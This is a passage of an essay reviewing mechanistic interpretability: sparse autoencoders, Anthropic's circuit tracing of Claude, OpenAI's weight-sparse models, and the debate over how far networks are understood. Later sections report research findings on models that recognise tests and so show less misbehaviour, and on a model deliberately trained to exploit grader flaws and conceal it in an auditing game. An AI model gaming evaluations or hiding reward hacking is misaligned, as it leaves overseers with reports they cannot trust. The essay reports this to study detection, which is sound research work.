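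They first looked for every circuit, meaning a set of parts that could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to interpret its units as logical operations, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activity. There were 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also took two ways of computing XOR and looked for places in the network where the intermediate steps might be. They tested each candidate by changing the activity there and checking whether the output changed as predicted. Both ways of computing XOR passed, in 159 different placements.

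*Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the study, gives an example simple enough to check by hand. A network has three hidden units. The first copies input x, the second copies input y, and the third is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output is 1 if the first unit plus the second minus twice the third is more than ½. Two students explain it differently:

- Alice subtracts the third unit from each of the others. This gives "x but not y" and "y but not x", and the output is 1 if either is true.
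- Bob uses "not both", which is 1 minus the third unit, and "at least one", which is the first plus the second minus the third. The output is 1 if both are true.

| x | y | Hidden units | Alice's two signals | Bob's two signals | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

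Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and follow the same rules but propose different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Alice's and Bob's explanations are incompatible by this definition, but they predict the same value for every hidden unit on every input, and either person could derive the other's signals with simple arithmetic. They describe the same thing in different ways, as two people might describe 12 eggs as three rows of four and four columns of three.

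The dispute over the addition networks was more substantial, because the Clock and Pizza accounts predict different activity inside the network, which researchers could check. The strategy based on the Chinese remainder theorem describes both methods at a more general level, so it could be true alongside either. Méloux and colleagues count explanations without separating real disagreements from differences in wording, so their count of 45,543 probably overstates the problem.

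Some of the 85 circuits may also be mechanisms the network could use but does not. If a network contains two copies of the same mechanism, either can produce the right answers without the other, but an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for all of the network's activity and justify any omissions. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, and in their experiments that preference did not single out one explanation.

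So the phrase "the complete explanation of a network" is misleading, because a network may have more than one. Its meaning is clear only once we specify which inputs the explanation must cover, which inner steps it must match, and how closely. The possibility of several complete explanations makes the no-shortcut premise harder to defend, because a single complete description much shorter than the network would refute it. It also makes explanations less reassuring for safety, because an account can pass every test and still get the mechanism wrong.

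Méloux and colleagues also consider a more relaxed view, that several explanations of a network are acceptable if each lets people predict and control it. Physicists accept something similar, since classical mechanics has two standard formulations that look quite different but make the same predictions.

It is unclear whether larger networks have the same problem. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. But when they trained a small network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to four. Language models must fit many tasks into their weights, which may leave less room for alternative explanations.

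## Language models and explanations larger than the model

The networks in the last section each had one task. A language model has many, and a single unit may respond to legal citations, Korean text and recipes, because the model represents more features than it has units. Researchers therefore look for features in patterns of activity across many units, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and the resulting description can be several times larger than the model. According to the objection, a complete explanation would be at least this large. These descriptions are incomplete, but we can use them to check whether a description larger than a network has to be as hard to understand as the network itself.

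### A dictionary of features

At any layer, GPT-2 small represents each word it reads as a list of 768 numbers, x. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list in two steps, which Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, gives in this form:

f = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first step calculates how strongly each feature is present and replaces negative values with zero. The second multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the original list. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

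(squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (total strength of the active features)

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The second term multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's direction, so that the autoencoder can't lower the penalty just by using smaller strengths and longer directions. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between the two terms.

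For example, a network with two units can represent three properties of a text as directions 120 degrees apart: French as (1, 0), cooking as (−0.5, 0.87) and law as (−0.5, −0.87). A French text with strength 2 produces the activity (2, 0). A simple autoencoder measures this activity along the three directions, which gives 2, −1 and −1, and sets the negative values to zero. This correctly leaves only French. If the text is also about cooking, with strength 1, the activity becomes (1.5, 0.87) and the measurements are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The autoencoder then underestimates French and misses cooking. Two units can therefore represent three features, but only if the features rarely occur together.

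A typical dictionary for GPT-2 small might have 24,576 features at each of the 12 layers, or 32 for every number in the list. Each feature needs 768 weights to detect it and another 768 to write it back. With the smaller terms bₑ and b_d included, the total is

12 × (2 × 768 × 24,576 + 24,576 + 768) = 453,288,960

The dictionary has 3.6 times as many weights as the model, which has 124 million. At 500 weights to a page, the dictionary would fill about 1,800 volumes and the model 500. A reader would need both sets, because the autoencoders rewrite the model's activity at 12 places but don't calculate how activity at one place leads to activity at the next.

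Researchers don't have to read those decimals, because they can look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "French" or "the word 'digital'". With ten words per label and 500 words per page, labels for all 294,912 features would fill about 12 volumes. Following the model on a single word takes far fewer labels. If 50 features are active at each of the 12 layers, the reader has 600 labels to look up, or 12 pages, instead of 9,216 numbers they can't interpret. The dictionary can be enormous, like a map that zooms, because readers need only a small part of it at a time.

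But the 12 volumes of labels omit details that the 1,800 volumes of weights specify, such as how strongly the feature labeled "French" responds to an English sentence with two French words in it. Nobody can read the weights, so the readable part of the description is much smaller than the model but less faithful to it. To refute the size premise with a dictionary of features, someone would have to show that the labels are precise enough to replace the weights.

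### Tracing a sentence through Claude

A list of features is also an incomplete explanation, since it leaves out how the features affect one another. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on tracing these effects. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024.

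Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model, using features in place of the hidden units. Each feature detects something in the activity at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The replacement models keep the original models' attention, the mechanism that moves information between words.

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
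|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest version | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active on a typical word or word fragment | 88 | 235 |
| Error in reproducing the hidden units' output | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The largest replacement for the research model chose the same next word as the original in about 50 percent of cases. This test was harder than ordinary text because it used only words that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, an explanation that disagrees with the original this often does not reproduce its output faithfully.

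These replacement models are far larger than the models they explain. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with two million features for Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion weights, would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to train on a billion words and word fragments. Training usually takes about six operations per weight for each of these, so the replacement would have roughly

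3.8 × 10²⁰ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 63 billion weights

That is more than 20 times as many weights as Gemma has. The estimate for the nine-billion-weight version of Gemma implies about 380 billion weights, roughly 40 times as many. Most of these weights give each feature a separate output direction for every later layer. The computing time is modest, at about 210 hours on one H100 chip for the smaller version and 3,844 for the larger.

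To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the replacement model's activity differs from the original's, and hold the attention fixed. The corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. The researchers then draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the corrections and the possible outputs. Each connection shows how much one node adds to another.

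Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". A weaker path goes directly from Dallas to "Austin". The researchers tested the path through Texas in Claude itself by suppressing the Texas features and activating California features. Claude then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step is real, so the short explanation is at least partly faithful to Claude's mechanism.

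When Claude adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the sum and another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers inverted the features for the 6, Claude answered 98, which is wrong only in the last digit.

In the research model, 2,931 features are prominent when it adds two-digit numbers, whereas a formula with 11 numbers explained most of what the small network did when it added modulo 113. Some of the difference may come from the method of analysis rather than the model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the most compact way to divide up the computation, and another team has found a version of the Clock method in language models. There may therefore be a shorter account of how the research model does the same sums.

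### How much the traces explain

The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues prune the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the connections and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. They show one graph, for a prompt that ends in an acronym, at four levels of pruning. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph.

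| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The first 27 nodes account for more than half, and the last 99 add only four percentage points. This is the heavy tail that Lillicrap and Kording expected, though within a single prompt. It also shows that an explanation short enough to fit in a diagram can be useful and still leave out a lot. Lindsey and colleagues write that a faithful description apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", and that there is almost always more to a mechanism than their account of it. This is fairly strong support for the no-shortcut premise, because they would like short explanations to exist. But it concerns only one method, and Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study shows that a method can miss a short explanation.

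Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method works, the overall picture usually becomes clear within one or two hours, and follow-up experiments take longer. In a summary of the research, Anthropic estimates that the work takes a few hours even for prompts of tens of words. At an hour and a half each, analyzing a million prompts would take 750 people one year, and three-quarters of the graphs might explain little.

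Some of the failures have a known cause. In one prompt, Claude must choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, and it correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph shows that Claude answers "B" because of features active on the text of option B. It doesn't show how Claude identified 1945 as the right answer, because that part of the computation happens in attention, which the method doesn't explain.

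In another prompt, a user asks for malware in deliberately garbled spelling and Claude refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words are corrections, so nobody can trace where the refusal came from. An average error of 21.7 percent therefore understates the problem for safety, because the error is likely to be worst on strange inputs, which people who want to misuse a model have reason to write.

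A larger dictionary of features reduces the error, but it divides familiar ideas into pieces that a reader has to put back together by hand. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a feature that meant "the next word is 'during'". They found features that covered some of the contexts but none that was active on all 12, and features seemed to become more specialised as the dictionary grew. Dutton and Starbuck described this trend, in which a model becomes less understandable as it becomes more complete. The added detail did not make the explanation more faithful to Claude's mechanism, since larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting how a change to one feature would affect later layers.

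Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about using the method to certify that a model is safe, and they expect that finding no problems would provide only modest reassurance. They don't give a miss rate, but if the method missed dangerous mechanisms three times out of four, finding nothing would raise the probability that a model is safe from 50 to only 57 percent, by the earlier calculation for failed searches.

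### The case against the whole project

Two months later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in their AI Frontiers essay that researchers should scale down mechanistic interpretability. They reasoned that if a paragraph could explain terabytes of weights, we might not have needed such a complex system. They quoted Geoffrey Hinton's similar remark from 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in a picture, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

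For some networks, the right response is that we didn't need such a complex system. The addition network, for example, performed slightly worse than the short formula that explained it. Hinton's remark shows that people failed to write the rules by hand, but as with expert systems, that doesn't mean nobody could extract them from a trained network. Still, a paragraph that explained everything a language model does would be astonishing, and hardly anyone in the field expects one.

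Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience, listing methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affect a classifier's output, hardly changed when researchers replaced the weights in some layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different collection of sentences. A Google DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla that handled one task, but the explanation became less accurate when the task's format changed slightly.

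These examples show that an explanation can look convincing and be wrong, but not that correct explanations are impossible. Some of the failures were found only because interpretability researchers tested their own methods.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study storms rather than molecules. They favour representation engineering, which finds directions in a model's activity for broad properties such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour when engineers remove entire layers, which is a reason to study the whole rather than the parts. This also counts against the no-shortcut premise, because if a model does nearly the same thing without a layer, a description that omits the layer is shorter and nearly as accurate.

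### New words for a machine's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, also reject an exhaustive map of a network's features and circuits. They argue that such a map would not scale to large models, and that even the worm's complete wiring diagram has not led to a meaningful understanding of the worm. The second argument is weak, because the worm's diagram leaves out most of what corresponds to a network's weights. They cite Borges in defence of abstraction, pointing out that nobody would want to explain an AI system by describing the atoms in its chips.

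Hewitt and colleagues regard the problem as one of communication. Machines and people sort the world into different concepts, so a model may use some for which people have no word. Someone could describe such a concept in a paragraph each time it came up, but a new word would be easier to use and to combine with others. A successful word is general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative. They place such words between the full mechanism, which is too detailed, and tests of behaviour, which reveal too little.

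The experiments used Gemma, a language model from Google. They added a word to its vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents it, which would be 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The model's other weights stayed the same, so it behaved exactly as before whenever the new word was absent. The training data consisted of requests that contained the word, each with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training adjusted the word's numbers until the preferred response became more likely.

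The first new word replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. In the test, Gemma never met the length requirement when the request used "ensure", but met it much more often when the request used the new word.

The second new word was used to request variety. Without it, Gemma strongly preferred 5 and 7 when guessing a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69 percent of the time, but Gemma had only about a 20 percent chance of finding it within 100 tries. The new word made its guesses far more varied.

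Both of these words stand for something people already understood, so they are more useful for controlling Gemma than for understanding it. In the third experiment, the researchers tried to learn something from Gemma instead. Gemma scored its own responses to each request, and the researchers trained a word to stand for the difference between the best and the worst. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma gave one in effusive language. When asked for one that was extremely not "good", it refused on the grounds that the recipe might be unsafe. Across 50 samples of each kind, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively.

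So the word did pick up something about Gemma's standards, including that it rates refusals poorly. But the researchers could also see this from the scores, without a new word. An earlier study of the chess program AlphaZero, co-authored by Been Kim, is a better example of what they have in mind. The team extracted concepts that human players did not have and taught them to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters learned something new about chess, although they could not have reconstructed AlphaZero from it. Such partial understanding gives a safety auditor no way to know how many concepts are still missing.

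### Networks built to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried changing the network instead of the explanation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each part of the model after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then had so few connections that a person could follow them.

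They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other part of the model at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works like this:

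1. One unit becomes active on any opening quotation mark.
2. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. When the text is about to end, attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.
4. The copied value makes the model choose the matching mark.

The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which are in the circuit, so the researchers hope people can eventually find such circuits without choosing a task first.

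A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this explanation, which has 7 nodes and 4 connections, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out a bracket. When they tested this, the model made the error, which nobody had noticed before, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, which the explanation did not describe.

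These models also complicate the idea of size. When the researchers made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. The wider model has more positions for weights, but a description can skip the zeros. If a million weights out of a billion are nonzero, recording each one takes about 11 bits for its position and 16 for its value, so the whole model fits in about 3.4 megabytes instead of 2 gigabytes. Counting every position as a weight leads to the conclusion that the larger network is easier to understand. This is less paradoxical when size is measured by description length, because the wider model's description is hardly any longer.

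Gao and colleagues call their readable models "extremely inefficient" to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand took about a day of a researcher's time, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple. They also report early results from training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate the activity of each into the other's. If this works on a larger scale, the sparse model could serve as a replacement model for one that people already use.

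*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a later replication by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, raised doubts about the circuits. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits and that these look interpretable. But the search method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". That circuit had about 30 nodes and was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. If the search can find a circuit for something the model never learned to do, finding one doesn't prove that the model uses it.

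In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The researcher searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit could get all of these right by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81 percent, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero. These circuits were small and readable, but they followed a different rule from the model's.

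The researcher blames the search method rather than sparse training. The replication also set silenced units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages, which the researcher thinks might have given more faithful circuits. The circuits had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. These explanations may therefore seem short partly because they leave out things the model needs.

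### How much to aim for

In December 2025, Leo Gao defended the goal of full understanding in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which shows a small and often misleading part of what the program is doing. A programmer using a proper debugger can discover several false assumptions at once. Gao also thinks that knowledge of why a safety method works is more likely to carry over to future models, or at least to give some warning before the method fails.

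As evidence of progress, Gao compares the sparse models' circuits with one published in 2022 for working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The 2022 circuit included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and did not cover the hidden units. The sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. Gao admits that the comparison is not quite fair, since the new circuits come from models trained to have them. The next target would be a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, from 2018. Gao also concedes that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, and that full understanding may be impossible.

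A commenter on the post replied that reality is very detailed, that AI systems inherit much of the detail, and that "a human can't contain all of it". Gao could answer that a person only needs to be able to look up the relevant part for any given question. The commenter anticipated this, arguing that to be certain of the answer, the person would also have to know that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it, which would again require examining everything. This is a good argument about certainty, but it leaves room for answers that are only well supported. The commenter has become less optimistic about those too, partly because networks can compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments harder to interpret. The commenter also doubts that a project that settles for such answers still deserves to be called ambitious.

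Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, has become more pessimistic. After interviewing him in 2025, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". That December, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach, and that the error left by dictionaries of features showed no sign of going away. Models had also become harder to explain because they now reasoned at length and used tools, so a single answer could depend on thousands of steps.

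The team now chooses a practical problem and measures whether a method helps to solve it. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on a set of existing tests had fallen to zero, partly because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionaries of features did no better. Nobody had a full account of how the model recognised a test, but the researchers still discovered that the original result was misleading.

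This is a clear counterexample to the completeness premise, at least when the purpose is to detect a problem. It is less useful for showing that there is no problem, because the 8 percent figure is the rate after one intervention, and a model might recognise tests in some other way that the direction doesn't capture. Google DeepMind makes the related point that researchers can become very good at a substitute task without getting closer to their real goal, so they have to keep checking that progress on the task still brings progress towards the goal.

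The team's record also qualifies Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns have been roughly nonexistent. Google DeepMind found dictionaries of features disappointing for detecting harmful requests and for removing knowledge from a model, but still considers them a powerful way to discover things nobody had thought to look for. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude plans ahead when it writes poetry. Before starting the second line of a couplet, it often activates features for words that could rhyme at the end.

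### Machines as readers

A machine might read an explanation that no person has time to read. Ten-word labels for the 30 million features of Claude's replacement model would fill about 1,200 volumes of 500 pages each. A person reading a page a minute for eight hours a day would need more than three years to finish them, but many copies of a language model could read them quickly. Ameisen and colleagues remark in passing that features have to be interpretable to people, but that it may one day be enough for AI to interpret them.

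In early 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used language models to score how interpretable their features were and to suggest labels, but generally found people's labels more reliable. No automatic method could group related features well enough for their purposes. The researchers had also misread several arithmetic features when they had only examples of text to go on, which they discovered by checking the features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They expect finer distinctions, such as those between dozens of features for refusing a request, to require better-than-human labelling. By December, Google DeepMind counted it among the field's successes that some investigations had become systematic enough for AI agents to carry out.

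Whether a person then understands anything depends on the machine's output. Suppose an AI system reads a dictionary of 30 million features and reports that the model averages its bracket signal over the whole text. A person can understand this sentence, work out that long lists should cause mistakes, and test the prediction. The person has the explanation even though the machine did the searching, much as Shiu and colleagues did once a simulation had reduced the fly's brain to 14 neurons.

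If the AI system reports instead that it has read everything and found no mechanism for deception, the person understands the model no better than before. If the report is true, though, the person has learned something important. Mathematicians were in a similar position in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases and proved that four colours are enough for any map. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem, though many complained that the proof didn't show why it was true. They could at least check the program, which followed rules that people had written. An AI system that judges whether a feature looks dangerous follows no such rules, and nobody can fully explain that system either.

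Lindsey and colleagues hold that "Interpretability is ultimately a human project", and that its methods are useful only if people can understand and trust them. But a safety auditor may not need to understand a method if there is a good enough reason to trust it.

One such reason would be a record of finding problems that somebody had hidden on purpose. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Other researchers competed to discover this hidden goal without knowing what it was. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for those flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. When they suppressed it and related features, the probability that the model would begin a telltale extra verse about the poem it had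 just written fell from about 48 to 12 percent.

Auditors could give an AI reader many models of this kind, some with hidden goals and some without, and count how many it judges correctly. This would measure how often the reader misses a hidden goal, which affects how much weight a failed search deserves, and nobody would have to read 1,200 volumes. The result would apply only to goals like the ones people had thought to plant.

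## Whether the list of weights is already the explanation

The research in the last section assumes that nobody understands a large network until someone has explained it. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject this assumption, arguing that experts already know how these networks work because they built them. The objection concludes that a complete explanation would be at least as hard to understand as the network, but this hardly matters if we already understand the network.

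### What the builders know

According to Guest and colleagues, experts know a network's structure because they designed it, and they also know what the network is for and which mathematical function they want it to approximate. The belief that networks are still baffling reminds Guest and colleagues of mysterianism, the view that people cannot understand the human mind. They consider applying this view to a machine inappropriate at best and malicious at worst, because it helps sell AI as something mysterious.

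Networks surprise the people who build them, but Guest and colleagues reply that every computational system behaves in ways we can't predict or control. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, soon swings unpredictably, yet physicists understand it. Guest and colleagues also compare networks to databases, where we may not know what data is inside, and ask why someone who understands a single unit should fail to understand thousands.

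One statement they object to is by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that people are right to be concerned that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* argues that the industry exaggerates its ignorance, but accepts that Amodei's statement is accurate about the inner workings of networks. Gyges's *Do we understand how neural networks work?* takes Amodei's side, but grants that people understand the mathematics of making networks, since otherwise they couldn't make them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a similar 2023 statement by Anthropic that researchers understand a trained network's mathematics exactly but not why it leads to the behaviour they see. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether knowing the mathematics amounts to understanding.

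The complaint dates back to at least 2016, when Yarkoni, in the workshop talk *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, called the claim that we don't understand neural networks "mysterian". Yarkoni found the claim surprising, because the people who make it often understand an enormous amount about their networks. Yarkoni also found it troubling, because it gives little hope of understanding what networks learn, though a discouraging claim can still be true. Yarkoni recommended studying architectures and algorithms instead of the information a network contains, which is close to what Lillicrap and Kording proposed three years later.

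"We don't understand networks" can mean that nobody understands them yet or that nobody ever could. Only the second claim resembles mysterianism, and most interpretability researchers would reject it, since it would make their work pointless. The objection based on Bonini's paradox is closer to mysterianism than anything Amodei wrote, because its claim is that even a finished explanation wouldn't help.

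### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated these kinds of knowledge by distinguishing three levels at which one can analyse a machine that processes information. The levels are easiest to see in the small network that learned to add modulo 113.

| Level | What it describes | The addition network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the machine computes, and why | The sum of two numbers, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more |
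| Algorithmic | How it represents information, and the steps it takes | It places the numbers on five circles and adds their angles |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps | 226,688 weights, multiplied and added on a computer chip |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that we know essentially everything, formally, about the implementation level of a neural network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that we tend to think we know the problem a model solves, because we specify its learning objective, but that we are far behind in explaining everything language models do. The knowledge that Guest and colleagues list covers the computational and implementation levels but not the algorithm.

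The algorithm doesn't follow from the other two levels in any obvious way. Early in training, the addition network had memorised the sums in its training data, and later it used circles to add. Its wiring, number of weights and purpose were the same throughout, so someone who knew only these could not tell which method it was using. The difference matters because the network did badly on sums it had not seen when it relied on memorisation. The weights did change, and they determine the method, but finding the method in them took a research project.

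Our knowledge of the computational level is also less certain than it seems. Engineers know which function they want a network to approximate, but the network may compute a different one. ARC wanted its 432-weight network to find the second-largest number in a list, but the network gives the right answer only 95.3 percent of the time. A language model's training data specify the next word only for the texts they contain, and nobody has written down the right continuations for texts outside the data.

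As for why thousands of units should be harder to understand than one, thousands of units can do things that one can't. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when ax + by is greater than a threshold t, and otherwise 0. No choice of a, b and t makes it compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs x and y is 1:

1. For the inputs 0 and 0 to give 0, t must be at least 0.
2. For 1 and 0 to give 1, a must be greater than t. For 0 and 1 to give 1, b must be greater than t.
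3. Then a + b is greater than 2t, and so greater than t.
4. So the inputs 1 and 1 give 1, but XOR requires 0.

A network with a few hidden units can compute XOR. Explaining how it does so requires describing how the units work together, which a complete account of each unit alone doesn't do.

A physicist can understand a double pendulum without being able to predict where it will be in five minutes. The physicist knows, without calculating its path, that it will never swing higher than its starting energy allows and that two almost identical starts will soon lead to different motions. A network is nearly the reverse, because anyone can predict its output exactly by running a copy, but it is hard to say much about the output without running the network.

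The comparison with databases has a similar weakness. In an ordinary database, the records are separate from the program that looks them up, which engineers wrote. In a network, the weights serve as both the records and the program. If a network holds its training data in compressed form, it also has some method of compression, which developed during training rather than being written by an engineer. The addition network eventually stopped relying on memorised sums, so a list of its stored data would not show what it had learned.

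Guest and colleagues are right that "nobody understands neural networks" is too sweeping, and that surprising behaviour alone doesn't make a machine mysterious. But they show only that people have a description of the network, which is consistent with the objection.

### A valid explanation with poor marks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree with them. They say a valid mechanistic explanation must be about the network rather than the larger system that uses it, refer to real things inside the network, give a causal chain without gaps, and make falsifiable predictions. The straightforward explanation, which is the full trace of a network's computation, meets all four conditions, but they still think it is a bad explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they assess it against criteria from the philosophy of science, the main ones of which are listed below.

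| Criterion | What a good explanation does | Straightforward explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits the observations | Passes |
| Precision | Makes narrow predictions that rule a lot out | Passes |
| Consistency | Avoids contradicting itself | Passes |
| Simplicity | Says a lot in little space | Fails |
| Unification | Connects different observations | Fails |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts things nobody had observed | Fails |
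| Being hard to vary | Stops working if someone changes its details | Fails |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general laws or principles | Fails |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important.

Some of these marks would change if the explanation were the weights themselves. A trace covers only one input, so it is fair to call it unfruitful. The trace for 50 + 80 can't be used to predict the output for 51 + 80. But Guest and colleagues mean the whole network, and its weights can be used to predict the output for every input, including untried ones. *Evaluating Explanations* measures fruitfulness by how probable an explanation makes future observations, and by that measure the weights score perfectly. They might also meet the standard for unification, because one set of numbers accounts for all the outputs, but they would still fail on simplicity and lawfulness.

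Being hard to vary is a more interesting case. The idea comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who contrasts two explanations of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad when her daughter is away. A different goddess with a different grievance would explain winter equally well. The modern explanation depends on the tilt of the Earth's axis, and nobody can replace the tilt with something else and still get the right seasons. *Evaluating Explanations* turns this into a formula. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

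log(probability of the observations, given E) − complexity of E

Suppose we measure complexity in bits and take logarithms to base 2. Replacing one 16-bit weight of GPT-2 small with an 8-bit approximation saves 8 bits, so the original is the better explanation only if the change makes the observations more than 2⁸ = 256 times less probable. If the observations are outputs recorded to the last decimal, the change will probably contradict many of them, which makes the weights hard to vary. But if we record only the words the model chose, changing one weight in 124 million will rarely make any difference, so the weights are easy to vary. Whether the weights count as hard to vary therefore depends on how closely we require the explanation to match the model's outputs.

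### At a given precision

Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit a general version of this point to Dmitry Vaintrob. "Dmitry's Koan", as they call it, is that there is no such thing as interpreting a neural network, "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". An explanation at the highest precision would include a lot of noise along with anything useful. They add that one must also choose how to measure precision.

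The addition network shows why both choices matter. The formula with 11 numbers explains the network's answers completely and its scores almost completely.

This is a problem for the completeness premise, which requires an explanation to account for "everything" but doesn't specify how precisely. The theorem that a short enough explanation must be wrong somewhere applies only to perfect precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that the right precision depends on the purpose. Monitoring or steering a network may require only a rough explanation, while a guarantee about a critical system may need a very precise one. Someone who wants such a guarantee can accept Vaintrob's remark and still ask for a very long explanation.

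### Explanatory optimism

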